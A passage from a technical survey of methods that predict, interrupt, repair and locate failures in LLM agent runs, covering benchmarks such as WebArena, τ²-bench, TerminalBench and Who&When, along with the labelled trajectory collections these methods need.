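Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on WebArena, τ²-bench, SkillsBench (tasks for agents that receive written instructions called skills) and TerminalBench (hard command-line tasks). Recall here counts only alarms raised before the last step. Lead is the share of a failed run that remains when the first alarm is raised, averaged over all failed runs. Failed runs that the monitor missed count as zero. The best baseline is the recurrent network from process monitoring.

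| Benchmark | H | Positive prefixes | AUPRC | Best baseline's AUPRC | Recall | False alarms | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 3 | 30% | 0.836 | 0.483 | 51% | 7% | 4% |
| WebArena | No limit | 80% | 0.953 | 0.888 | 66% | 9% | 40% |
| τ²-bench | 3 | 9% | 0.699 | 0.618 | 100% | 12% | 17% |
| τ²-bench | No limit | 43% | 0.855 | 0.720 | 88% | 11% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 3 | 9% | 0.591 | 0.468 | 74% | 9% | 6% |
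| SkillsBench | No limit | 77% | 0.967 | 0.870 | 70% | 10% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 3 | 7% | 0.556 | 0.489 | 96% | 10% | 22% |
| TerminalBench | No limit | 76% | 0.963 | 0.886 | 88% | 11% | 62% |

PrefixGuard had a higher AUPRC than every baseline at all 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Longer horizons gave earlier warnings but sometimes caught fewer failures, as on τ²-bench. On WebArena with H = 3, the average lead among the runs it caught was about 7% of the run, or one step in a run of 15.

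Some of the baselines have excellent recall but warn late. With H = 3, the process-monitoring network caught 98% of failures on SkillsBench and 99% on TerminalBench, but its leads were only 2.2% and 1.4%. A simpler statistical detector caught every failed run on three benchmarks, with leads of 4–8%. These methods seem to detect the end of a failed run, when it is too late to do much about it.

The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did poorly as a judge when Huang and colleagues gave it 200 prefixes from each benchmark and asked for the probability of failure within three steps. Its AUPRC was 0.450 on WebArena, 0.396 on τ²-bench, 0.080 on SkillsBench and 0.107 on TerminalBench. The last two are close to what random guessing would score. But the SkillsBench sample contained only about 17 positive prefixes, and the judge had to predict when each run would stop without having seen any examples.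 The judge might do better at predicting whether a run would eventually fail.

Long warning times need the most caution. With no limit on the horizon, PrefixGuard's first alarm on TerminalBench came, on average, about 29% of the way through the failed runs it caught. But TerminalBench has 34,397 runs of only 89 tasks, and every task in the test data also appears in the training data, so many of the early alarms could come from recognising a hard task. Huang and colleagues did not measure the monitor's performance on new tasks or new agents.

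The order of events was also less useful than PrefixGuard's design might suggest. A network given only the average of the step records so far did at least as well as the recurrent network in 15 of the 24 combinations. The recurrent network did better mostly at short horizons on WebArena and SkillsBench.

Some failures leave no time for a warning. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey tests a monitor that learns from healthy runs to predict the next step and warns when the sum of its prediction errors crosses a threshold. On an outside collection with 771 failed runs, 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the decisive error, and the monitor caught none of those. It caught 51% of the runs that continued for at least nine steps after the error, but only 7% of failures lasted that long.

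### Predicting failure from the first tool call

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tried to predict failure after a single tool interaction. Their agents searched for pages to answer HotpotQA questions, and the researchers controlled whether each run received the right pages, plausible pages that did not contain the answer, or off-target paragraphs. To predict failure, they used a logistic model of simple features from the first step, such as the word overlap between the question, the query and the result, the length of the text, and the number of hedging words.

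On questions outside the training data, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.796 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.849 for Llama 3.1 8B. Without the off-target runs, which are the easiest to spot, these fell to 0.751 and 0.763.

Most of this probably comes from the design of the experiment, because the first result revealed what kind of results the agent would get for the rest of the run. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer in 33.7% of runs with the right pages, 6.7% with plausible wrong pages and 2.0% with off-target paragraphs. At those success rates, and with equal numbers of each kind of run, a predictor given only the kind of page would have an AUROC of about 0.79, or about 0.71 without the off-target runs.

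When only the first search went wrong and later searches worked normally, the same predictor's AUROC fell to 0.516. The agent usually had time to find better evidence, and its answers were nearly as good as in fault-free runs. An alarm after one bad result would therefore interrupt many runs that were about to recover.

### When most runs succeed

Suppose that a monitor catches 70% of failed runs and falsely flags 10% of successful ones. Its precision depends on the failure rate p:

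precision = 0.7p / (0.7p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Failure rate | Failed runs flagged, per 1,000 runs | Successful runs flagged, per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 350 | 50 | 87.5% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |

To be right half the time at the 5% failure rate, the monitor would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 3.7%.

Failure rates on benchmarks are closer to the first row. Agents failed 34% of the τ²-bench runs that Huang and colleagues used, and 78% of the WebArena runs. On TerminalBench with no limit on the horizon, about 94% of the runs that PrefixGuard flagged had failed. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, that share would fall to 30% if the agent failed only 5% of its runs.

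A precision of 27% may be acceptable if an alarm only leads someone to review the run. In 1,000 runs with 50 failures, a reviewer who checked the 130 flagged runs would find 35 of the failures. An operator who automatically aborted those 130 runs would stop 95 that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate from 95% to 85.5%.

Raising an alarm at every mistake would make false alarms more common. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the newest language-model judges tested flagged a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs in one set and in all 10 in another.

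### Stopping a run to save compute

The simplest response to an alarm is to abort the run. This can't make the attempt succeed, but it saves the tokens the agent would have spent on the remaining steps.

A monitor that checks a run repeatedly can abort more successful runs than any single check would. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. If both checks stop the same successful runs, 98% continue, but if they stop different ones, only 96% do. Six such checks could leave as few as 88%.

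Ruan and colleagues place a check after each of the first six rounds (a round is one step). At each check, a logistic model estimates the risk of failure from the agent's hidden state at the end of its latest action and a few features of its behaviour. To decide how many false aborts to allow at each check, the researchers try all 46,656 combinations of six settings for six checks and choose the one that saves the most tokens while keeping enough of the successful runs. One of the settings switches a check off, which is useful when the signal appears late. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, predicting failure from hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.591 after the first round and 0.896 after the third.

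The table shows the share of generated tokens saved when the target was to keep 90% or 95% of successful runs. The figures in brackets are for the best single check. TextCraft is a text game about crafting items from recipes.

| Environment and model | Saved at 90% | Saved at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.2% (40.1%) | 45.0% (25.8%) |
| TextCraft, Llama 3.2 3B | 34.7% (22.0%) | 17.2% (10.7%) |
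| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% (29.9%) | 26.8% (14.3%) |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 35.9% (19.2%) | 20.6% (8.0%) |
| WebShop, Llama 3.2 3B | 24.7% (2.8%) | 13.6% (1.1%) |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% (8.3%) | 41.5% (3.8%) |

The savings varied a lot with how the researchers split the data. The 41.5% in the last row has a standard deviation of 15.8 points over 20 splits.

Behaviour alone was a weaker early signal than hidden states. At the 95% target, the behavioural model saved 9.9% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, while a model using only hidden states saved 41.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B on TextCraft, the figures were 24.8% and 42.2%. The behavioural model was barely better than chance after the first round and became useful only around the third or fourth, when more than a third of runs had finished. Adding behaviour to the hidden states saved no more tokens. But the behavioural model had only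 five simple inputs, such as average token log-probability, message length and the number of earlier errors. A fuller record of each step, like PrefixGuard's, might narrow the gap.

For Qwen2.5-7B on TextCraft, hidden states predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.86 after one round. It seems unlikely that enough attempts had already gone wrong by then to explain this score. Ruan and colleagues kept the tasks in the training and test data separate, so memorised tasks can't explain it either, but the hidden states may still reflect how hard the task is. That hardly matters if the operator only wants to save tokens by abandoning tasks the agent can't do, but it matters more if the operator plans to try again, since the next attempt would face the same difficulty.

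The monitor also has to save enough to cover its cost. Ruan and colleagues calculate the number of runs needed to break even by dividing the cost of collecting runs and training by the net saving per run. If an operator collects 800 runs and the monitor then saves 45% of tokens, breaking even takes about 1,800 more runs, not counting the cost of running the monitor. A formal guarantee on false aborts requires still more successful runs.

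Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to ask the agent itself. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run as soon as the agent predicts that it cannot finish the task. Depending on the model, stopping early saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens but also had the highest rate of false aborts, at 6.6%.

Wang and colleagues' monitor for coding agents is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps, so it doesn't need the agent's internal states. The researchers trained it on runs by Qwen3.6-27B and tested it on new tasks with that model and three others, including the closed Gemini 3 Flash. With a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor saved 14.6–20.4% of all tokens. For Qwen3.6-27B it saved 20.4%, and a rule based only on the number of steps saved more than half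 as much, 11.4%.

*Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run when its predictor is confident that the run will succeed or fail. On τ²-bench, it stopped 45% of runs early, predicted the outcome correctly in 84% of them, and saved 20% of the steps. On AgentClinic, a set of simulated medical consultations, its predictions were near chance. Stopping a run because it will probably succeed is useful for measuring an agent's success rate, but not when a customer needs the agent to finish the task.

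### Rescuing a run

To rescue a run, an operator has to change what the agent does next, and this can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, write the change in the success rate as

gain = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Intervening helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d), where p is the failure rate without intervention, r is the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d is the share of successes that it turns into failures.

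One monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. Researchers tested two ways to respond when it predicted failure. The system either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. They tested each method with and without recalibrated probabilities, and none of the four versions improved any of three models on HotpotQA or GAIA. For MiniMax-M2.1 on HotpotQA, even the best version lowered the success rate from 64.0% to 38.5%.

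ALFWorld was different because the agents nearly always failed there. In a 50-task pilot, Qwen3-8B failed about 89% of the time (p). Warnings rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (r) and broke 56% of those that would have succeeded (d). The break-even failure rate was therefore 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, adding a warning raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The estimate of d is rough because it rests on only five or six successful tasks, and some of the apparent damage may be ordinary variation between two attempts at the same task.

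Wang and colleagues found that restarting coding runs after an alarm helped Qwen3.6-27B only when the new attempt had access to the old attempt's code edits. They set a target false-alarm rate of 25% to catch more failures. Restarting from scratch left the success rate almost unchanged, at 66.8% compared with 66.6%. Success rose to 71.8% when the agent could inspect, apply or ignore the old edits, without access to the old conversation. At a 10% target, three models gained 3 to 4 percentage points but used 20.5–36.9% more tokens overall. At 5%, the monitor saved compute but stopped too few runs for restarts to help much.

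A correct alarm is also of little use if the agent has no better option. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the result unless the two versions were similar. It let no corrupted results through to Qwen2.5-7B. With 70% of results corrupted, the filter raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 4.8. With no search results, Qwen scored 22.3 and Llama only 2.9, so Llama had little ability to answer without search.

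Interventions work better when they address a specific problem. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to examine the agent's last five steps. If an action has an invalid format, Sentry prompts the agent for a corrected one. If the agent is looping or its reasoning doesn't match what it has observed, Sentry gives it a diagnosis and up to five lessons from earlier repairs. Sentry then monitors the next ten steps and stores a new lesson only if the agent appears to have recovered, which it judges without access to the benchmark's score.

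With Qwen3.5-9B as both the agent and the monitor, Sentry did better than four other intervention methods:

| Benchmark and measure | Agent alone | Best other method | Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, average reward | 0.170 | 0.264 | 0.468 |
| AppWorld (simulated apps), checks passed | 25.6% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Lite, tasks solved | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| Mind2Web Replay (recorded websites), steps completed | 42.0% | 68.7% | 73.6% |

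Without Sentry, the agent was weak, completing a purchase in only 23 of 100 WebShop tasks. With Sentry it completed a purchase in 79, but the number of fully correct purchases rose only from 6 to 14. In Mind2Web Replay, the agent also gets feedback when an action is wrong, based on the reference solution, which real websites don't provide.

Ji and colleagues' best evidence comes from 200 points at which Sentry gave this kind of guidance. They copied the run at each point and continued one copy with the guidance and one without. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the guided copies and 33.5% of the others, so about a third of the alarms were about problems that it would have overcome anyway. The final score was higher with guidance in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and lower in 25, so the guidance sometimes did harm.

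Sentry had to be selective about when it gave guidance. When it gave guidance at every scheduled check, whether or not it had found a problem, the WebShop reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 that the agent achieved alone. Overall, Sentry used 1.54 times as many tokens as the agent alone.

Two much simpler checks worked far better than the statistical monitor in Dubey's tests on tasks where the agent gathers figures with tools and reports a total. One check recalculates the total from the results the agent received, and the other confirms that the agent made every required call. On one set of runs, the two checks caught 96% of failures and flagged none of the 63 successful runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of successful runs.

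After an alarm, Dubey returned the run to the last step at which the agent had gathered information and let it continue from there. The table covers 55 failed runs, each repaired three times with each method:

| What the agent received | Failures recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain retry) | 16% | 14.7 |
| The name of the failed check | 45% | 6.4 |
| A request to check its work | 36% | 5.8 |
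| The details of the error, with values | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

Only the 45% recovery rate was clearly better than a plain retry after correcting for the number of comparisons. Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. It broke no successful runs, because the checks had not flagged any. In Vasudev and colleagues' formula, p = 0.48, r = 0.45 and d = 0 give a gain of about 22 points, close to the 21 that Dubey measured.

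Few tasks have an answer that a program can recalculate so easily. When Dubey used the statistical monitor's alarms in 25 runs with planted faults, a retry fixed the problem in four of the five runs where the agent had drifted from its goal. Retrying did not help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result again. Agents caught in loops did not recover either, but the system stopped them after 10 steps instead of 30.

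## Can the features name the step that went wrong?

To repair a failed run, an operator has to choose which step to restart from, and a verdict of failure on the whole run doesn't help with that choice. Dubey went back to the last step at which the agent had gathered information. This works only if the agent had gathered the right figures and made its mistake afterwards, for example in adding them up.

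### Several faulty steps, or none

Most methods for step attribution look for a decisive error, meaning a step whose correction would have let the run succeed. A run can contain several, and Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, follow the usual convention of taking the earliest:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t makes the run succeed

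The correction changes only one action, and the later steps then follow from the corrected action. Many other steps may look wrong without meeting this condition. Naagarajan and Streif examined 143 agent runs in which people had marked every error. About 81% of the runs had more than one error, and the average was four.

Omissions are harder to fit into this scheme. In the earlier airline run that ended in a hand-off to a human, the hand-off counts as decisive under the definition above, because the run would have succeeded if the agent had made the required change instead. But the hand-off did no damage, and the change was still possible after the agent stopped. Naagarajan and Streif use a stricter definition, in which the decisive step is the one that puts the goal out of reach, and no step in this run did that.

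### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, released in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of LLM agents on research and web tasks. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 come from a hand-crafted system and average 52 steps.

The first methods gave a language model the log and asked it which step went wrong. The best method picked the exact step in 25.5% of the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8% of the hand-crafted ones, compared with 12.0% and 4.2% for choosing a step at random.

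RAFFLES now has the best result on the algorithm-generated runs, at 51.6%. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, reached 50.0% on those runs, which they present as the best result, but their comparison leaves out RAFFLES. EMFA has the best result on the other set, at 32.8%. On each set, the top method leads the next by the equivalent of only two runs.

The choice of language model makes a bigger difference. EMFA scored 50.0% with GPT-4o but about 40% with three other models. An earlier method, CHIEF, had a published score of 45.6% on the same runs, but a later team that tried it with three models got between 27.0% and 37.3%.

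Accuracy can look much higher when near misses count as correct. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.8% accuracy within three steps on the algorithm-generated runs, while exact-step accuracy in the same tests was about 30%. But those runs have at most ten steps, so a window of three steps on either side covers most of a run.

Some of the remaining errors are disagreements about which step to mark. Bi and colleagues found runs with several plausible failure points. Who&When's labels generally mark the first mistake, but the researchers' system often chose a later step in the same chain of events when it used GPT-5.1.

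### Tracing an error back to its source

A wrong value early in a run can make every later step look wrong. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks at how steps depend on one another.

Suppose that a team of agents must report the combined population of two towns. Step 1 finds the first town's population, and step 2 mistakenly takes the figure for the second town's county. Step 3 looks up the mayors, step 4 adds the two figures, step 5 repeats the sum, and step 6 reports it. FALAT would work through the run roughly as follows:

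1. **Set expectations.** A language model describes how the task should go, using the request, the agents' roles, the tools and the wrong answer. It doesn't see the steps in between, so the agents' own reasoning can't mislead it.
2. **List suspects.** The model summarises the run at three levels of detail and picks out steps that conflict with the expectations or with their own results.
3. **Label the links.** Step 4 builds on step 2, so the blame moves back to step 2. Step 5 is redundant, and step 3 is a dead end because nothing uses its result. Other labels mark steps that correct an earlier error or introduce a new one.
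4. **Test the best candidates.** For up to three steps, the model judges whether the error began there and whether fixing it would give the right answer. It chooses the earliest step that passes.
5. **Check the neighbours.** The model compares its choice with the two steps on either side and may change its mind.

The test in stage 4 is a judgement by a language model. Nobody reruns the agents to see whether the fix works.

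On Who&When, FALAT found the exact step that went wrong in at most 46.0% of algorithm-generated runs and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones. Even when answers within five steps of the error counted as correct, it located at most 53.4% of the errors in the hand-crafted runs. When Rafi and colleagues removed the labelled links from the method, accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on the algorithm-generated runs and 3.4 on the hand-crafted ones. Removing the three-level summary instead lowered it by 10.3 and 5.0 points, so much of the benefit seems to come from organising a long log.

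EMFA also traces dependencies, but it adds a search for loops in which the agents pursue the same goal without progress. Removing the loop search lowered EMFA's accuracy on algorithm-generated runs from 50.0% to 33.3%. Repetition may therefore help to locate a failure as well as detect it. However, removing the loop search also halved the maximum number of candidates EMFA could consider, which may account for some of the drop.

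### Measuring departure from healthy runs

A second approach, used in *Error Trace Regression*, gives each step an anomaly score for how far it departs from a reference built from successful runs. A regression then uses the score and the step number to estimate the probability that the run will fail.

On ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, the method had a sensitivity (recall) of 0.81 for root-cause steps, compared with 0.47 for methods based on log-probabilities and 0.23 for judging by the final outcome. Recall doesn't penalise steps wrongly flagged as root causes, so 0.81 isn't comparable with the exact-step accuracies on Who&When. The step number is one of the regression's inputs, so the result could also partly reflect where in a run errors usually occur.

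An unusual step may not be the one that went wrong. An agent that misreads a date may carry on normally for ten steps and behave oddly only when a tool rejects its request. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that hidden states alone only weakly separated root-cause steps from other steps, and trained another model to bring out the difference.

Naagarajan and Streif tried a simple way to find the step that went wrong, using the kinds of features described earlier. They scored each step for signs of errors and retries, repetition, and drift from the task, then picked the step with the highest total. On Who&When's hand-crafted runs, this method was right 17.2% of the time, compared with 12.1% for always picking the last step, but the two methods differed on only three runs. On the algorithm-generated runs, it was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always picking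 the first step.

### Replaying a run to find the point of no return

τ-bench records success in a database, so Naagarajan and Streif could test their stricter definition directly. They first apply the correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. Then they replay the failed run up to each step in turn and check whether the correct actions can still produce that state. The decisive step is the first one after which they can't.

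Suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from an order that allows only one exchange. After looking up the order, the agent can still exchange both items together. It can no longer do so once it has exchanged the keyboard alone, so replay confirms that exchange as the decisive step.

Replay confirmed a decisive step in 66 of 596 failures by Llama 3.1 8B (11.1%). The share was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. The other 530 failures were omissions. For these, the convention is to mark the point where the agent gave up, which is either the hand-off to a human or the last step that used a tool.

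That convention puts most labels at the end of the run. On three sets of failed runs, always picking the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Picking the step whose hidden state differed most from those in successful runs was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time. Many of the runs were also very short. In the set where the last-step rule scored 88%, 14 of the 34 runs had only one step.

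Language-model judges did worse than the last-step rule on these sets too, partly because they looked for an early cause. When Naagarajan and Streif prompted one judge to mark the give-up point, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another. They also scored position rules on 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step. The best rule was right 44% of the time, about the same as a random choice (42.5%).

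Replay finds the step where the damage happened, which may be well after the mistake, because only an action that changes the database can put the goal out of reach. If an agent misreads the policy at step 2 and makes a forbidden change at step 6, replay marks step 6.

The share of failures with a confirmed step also depends on the environment. It was 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench telecom tasks but 7.6% for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified. The coding test checked whether the project could still pass after a reference repair. When it checked only whether the reference patch would still apply, the coding share rose to 52.4%.

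### Which methods beat a position rule

Naagarajan and Streif propose scoring a method by its gain over the best rule that ignores the content of the run:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best position rule

The position rules pick the first, middle or last step. The rule is chosen on half the runs and scored on the other half, so it isn't tested on the runs used to choose it. If a method is right 53% of the time and the last-step rule is right 88% of the time, the method's gain is −35 points.

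They also applied this correction to published Who&When results. One comes from *AgenTracer*, which describes an automatic way of labelling failed runs and a small model trained on the results. The table gives accuracy, followed by the gain in percentage points and its 95% interval:

| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best original method | 25.4%, +9.5 (−1 to 19) | 8.6%, −3.4 (−14 to 7) |
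| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3%, +21.4 (11 to 32) | 20.7%, +8.6 (−5 to 21) |
| CORRECT | 38.1%, +22.2 (12 to 33) | 17.2%, +5.1 (−7 to 17) |
| RAFFLES | 51.6%, +35.7 (25 to 46) | 27.6%, +15.5 (2 to 29) |
| CHIEF | not included | 29.3%, +17.2 (2 to 31) |

RAFFLES keeps a clear advantage on both sets. AgenTracer and CORRECT keep one on the algorithm-generated runs, and CHIEF keeps one on the hand-crafted runs. The same subtraction gives gains of about 30 and 17 points for FALAT, and about 34 and 21 for EMFA. When Naagarajan and Streif ran methods on agent runs themselves, no method's gain remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

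Always picking the second step is a stronger baseline. It is right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, more often than the best original method, but the newer methods in the table still beat it by at least 11 percentage points.

### How failures develop in coding agents

A single label also hides the time between an agent's mistake and the point where it can no longer recover. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) marked three points in each of 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents, and also studied 610 successful runs. The agents used seven models and three scaffolds to attempt 89 TerminalBench tasks.

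| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in, after which the agent never recovers | about 12 |
| First visible sign of failure | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median recovery window within a run was only one step, even though the first two medians are five steps apart. In 239 runs, however, the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent had settled on the wrong directory. It wrote every page there, and the first error message appeared at step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

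Unchecked assumptions of this kind caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other category. Missing knowledge caused 24.0%, and ignoring a stated requirement caused 14.9%. Agents also made mistakes in 71% of successful runs but recovered. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). In successful runs, agents responded to at least one signal 92% of the time, whereas in failed runs they did so before lock-in 37% of the time.

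Zhao and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 partial runs and asked whether lock-in had already happened. Its "yes" answers were correct 82% of the time, and it rarely answered "yes" before lock-in. But it detected only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements.

Lock-in is judged in hindsight and does not mean that recovery was impossible. Zhao and colleagues marked it in every failed run, whereas replaying the SWE-bench failures revealed a point of no return in only 7.6% of them. The benchmarks differ, and lock-in is also a different measure from a point of no return. A coding agent can usually undo its edits, so a run can remain repairable long after the agent has stopped trying the right thing.

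### What step labels add, and what they cost

Researchers can use step labels to test whether a method detects the cause of a failure or a later symptom. In the website run, one detector might respond to the bad command at step 2 and another to the error message at step 23. Both would correctly judge the finished run as failed, but only the first would give the operator a useful place to restart.

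Labelling steps by hand takes a lot of work. Two people reviewed each failed run that Zhao and colleagues studied, even though a language model had drafted the labels. The annotators agreed closely, but both had seen the same draft, which may have raised their agreement.

Planting faults takes less work than locating natural ones, because the location is known in advance. *Who&When Pro* describes replaying a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserting a failure, which produced 12,326 labelled runs. But this method only covers tasks that the agent could solve, and the planted faults may not resemble its natural mistakes. In tests by Bi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 read runs one step at a time and found the exact step that went wrong in 25.4% of Who&When's algorithm-generated runs, but in only 1.3% of their own runs with planted faults.

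*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* proposes learning attribution from failed runs without step labels, because such labels are costly and often ambiguous. Even without labels in training, measuring step accuracy requires runs in which someone has marked the step that went wrong.

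## Why are logged runs with outcome labels needed, and how many?

Step labels help to locate an error, but every detector described so far also depends on simpler outcome labels, which record whether the whole run succeeded. Developers use outcome labels to learn whether a high value of a feature suggests failure or success, to set an alarm threshold, and to measure how well the detector works.

### What the labels are for

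It is often hard to guess whether a feature signals failure or success. More loops were associated with failure in SWE-agent's coding runs but with success on WebArena, where a detector that treated loops as a warning had an AUROC of 0.289. Reversing the detector would give 1 − 0.289 = 0.711, but outcome labels are needed to tell that it should be reversed.

A fixed rule, such as flagging any run in which the agent makes the same tool call three times, needs no training. But the choice between three identical calls and five depends on how often successful runs reach each number, and the operator can't find that out without knowing which runs succeeded.

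Measuring how well the rule works takes still more labels. Suppose it flags 120 of 1,000 runs, and the operator reads those 120 and finds that 84 failed. Those labels are enough to calculate its precision, which is 70%, but its recall also depends on how many of the other 880 runs failed. If the operator checks a random 100 of the 880 and finds five failures, the rule missed about 44 failures in all, and its recall is roughly 84/(84 + 44), or 66%.

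The rarer outcome limits how precisely anyone can measure a detector. The formula given earlier for the spread of a guessing detector's AUROC, applied to one pool of F failed and S successful runs, becomes

σ = √( (F + S + 1) / (12 × F × S) )

The main test set of Naagarajan and Streif has 596 failures and 64 successes, so σ is 0.038. About 230 runs split evenly between failures and successes would give the same precision. In an earlier set of runs with only 21 successes, the scores of their hidden-state and text detectors differed by 0.024 and had intervals about 0.2 wide. The difference was clear on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 852 times and the same two detectors scored 0.733 and 0.579.

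### Why the whole run has to be stored

A label is most useful when it comes with the complete trajectory. Thakur could measure vocabulary richness only because other teams had published their full runs, since it can't be calculated from the number of steps, tokens and errors. The standard trace format that Thakur examined has a field for the number of tokens a model wrote, but none for whether the model was repeating itself.

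Researchers can use a full text log to recover signals that nobody recorded during the run. Ruan and colleagues obtained hidden states by feeding logged runs back through the model that produced them. This requires the model's weights and everything the agent read, including the tool results.

Running the agent again is a poor substitute for a logged run, because the new attempt may have a different outcome, so the old label no longer applies. It is also expensive. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or nearly $2 each.

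### Why the runs should share tasks

If ten agents each attempt the same 100 tasks, and half the attempts at each task succeed, each task gives 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of one failure and one success. These 1,000 runs therefore give 2,500 comparisons between a failure and a success on the same task, whereas 1,000 runs on 1,000 different tasks give none.

Mehtiyev and Assunção showed that the link between trajectory length and failure reverses among runs of the same task. Earlier studies could not make this comparison because they covered only one to three agents.

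Variety among agents matters for a separate reason. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how reliably a benchmark ranks models when the scaffold can also change. In their analysis, the reliability of a ranking is

reliability = M / (M + T/n + A/k + E/(nk))

where n is the number of tasks and k the number of scaffolds. M is the variance between models that persists everywhere, T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, A is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and E is the remaining noise. More tasks shrink T/n and E/(nk) but leave A/k as it was. If A equals M and there are two scaffolds, reliability can never exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

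Hardy and colleagues found that on the website benchmark Online-Mind2Web, unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. They did not study failure detectors, but the same reasoning probably applies. Ten thousand runs in one scaffold provide good evidence about that scaffold, but very little about whether a detector will work in another.

### The main public collections

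Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 79 on the Lite leaderboard. Thakur downloaded 48,580 trajectories from Verified in early 2026, of which about 43,100 were in a readable form. There would be 67,000 trajectories if all 134 systems had supplied all 500 runs.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers nine benchmarks in areas including coding, customer service and web browsing. It launched with nine models in October 2025. A year later, Hardy and colleagues analysed 29,923 runs by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), Zhao, Gao and colleagues collected 58,095 trajectories from HAL, so the two teams must have selected or counted runs differently.

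Volunteers have compiled a collection of runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, found 52,104 entries in it, but a third had no recorded steps. CoderForge-Preview is larger, with 258,000 coding runs on 51,000 issues from 1,655 projects, or about five runs per issue, according to *SWE-Critix* (2026).

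| Collection | Labelled runs | Agents | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified submissions | 48,580 | 134 systems | Only Python bugs, and many runs missing |
| HAL | 29,923 | 54 models, 13 scaffolds | Few repeated attempts, and on some benchmarks few models tested in more than one scaffold |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, volunteers' collection | 34,462 with steps | 33 models, 9 scaffolds | Only 89 tasks |
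| CoderForge-Preview | 258,000 (60% successful) | 1 model, 1 scaffold | No variety of agents |
| Who&When | 184 | Teams of agents | No successful runs |

HAL's coverage of scaffolds varies by benchmark. On Online-Mind2Web, 10 of the 13 models ran in both scaffolds. The bug-fixing benchmark has 24 models but only 26 combinations of model and scaffold, so just two models ran in both. On the competitive programming benchmark, only one of the 13 models did. These last two benchmarks therefore provide very little data for separating the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

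Who&When is useful for step attribution, but it can't be used to measure how often a detector raises false alarms, because all of its runs failed. Other collections are unbalanced but still usable. Of the 8,337 WebArena runs that Cho and colleagues used, 13.4% succeeded, which is more than 1,100 runs.

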